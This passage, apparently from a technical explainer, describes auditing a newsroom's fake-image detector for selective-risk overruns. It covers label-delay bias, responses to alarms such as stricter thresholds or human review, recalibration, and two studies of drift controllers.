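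In an image test with one human label and 15 unlabelled images per step, combining the two detected an overrun modestly sooner than using human labels alone. The average risk passed its limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method with only human labels did so at about step 800. A monitor without human labels raised no alarm during the test. These times reflect a generous limit of 25% on the probability of a false alarm.

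### Late and selective labels

All of these tests need labels for a random sample of the detector's answers. A newsroom that learns about mistakes only from complaints will miss fakes that nobody recognises. Checking only the pictures that the detector left undecided gives no information about selective risk.

Labelling delays can bias even a random sample. A photographer may confirm a genuine picture within a day, while exposing a fake takes weeks. Suppose 10% of the answers are wrong, and after one week the newsroom has labels for 90% of the correct answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. The error rate among the labelled answers is then 3.6%, which appears to meet a 5% budget. To avoid this, the newsroom can wait until it has labelled the entire sample. If it can't wait, it can count every missing label as a mistake to get a cautious upper limit on the sample's error rate.

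### Responding to an alarm

Once an audit confirms an overrun, the operator can set a stricter threshold so the detector abstains more often, send inputs from a suspected new category to human reviewers, or recalibrate. The table compares the first two for a detector with a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5% on familiar inputs. A new category makes up a tenth of traffic. The detector answers 80% of its inputs, and half of those answers are wrong. The stricter threshold halves coverage on familiar inputs and lowers their selective risk to 2%.

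| Response | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 9.5% |
| Stricter threshold, new category answered half as often | 0.40 | 6.8% |
| Stricter threshold, new category answered as often as before | 0.44 | 10.7% |
| All of the new category sent to people | 0.72 | 5.0% |
| Filter sends 90% of the new category and 10% of familiar inputs to people | 0.66 | 5.5% |

Having people check the inputs that a filter flags works better here than a stricter threshold, provided the filter recognises inputs from categories absent from calibration. For 1,000 pictures a week, the imperfect filter raises the number that people must check from 200 to 344, while the stricter thresholds raise it to 560 or more.

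Recalibrating on labels from current traffic can produce a new certificate. Coverage then depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones in that traffic, and may fall to zero. Audited answers include no inputs on which the detector abstained, so they can only support a threshold at least as strict as the current one. A looser threshold also needs labels for those inputs. The newsroom should draw a fresh sample, because the audit stopped in response to accumulated mistakes.

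*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) sets thresholds from a moving window of human labels. After the data change, older labels stay in the window for a while and can prolong the overrun in false positives. A shorter window adapts faster but estimates the error rate less precisely.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, compared automatic responses to drift on a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late. Their controller computes an upper bound on recent risk from randomly chosen labels. If the bound exceeds 20%, it abstains or hands inputs to people, then restores an earlier model or retrains. A system that only raised alarms violated the risk limit 46 times, and one that abstained when uncertain violated it 14 times. The controller had no violations with the bound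 and seven without it. It recovered in 62 steps, compared with 160 for abstention alone, but its operating cost was two and a half times as high. The comparison leaves out coverage, so it doesn't show how many inputs the controller passed to people.
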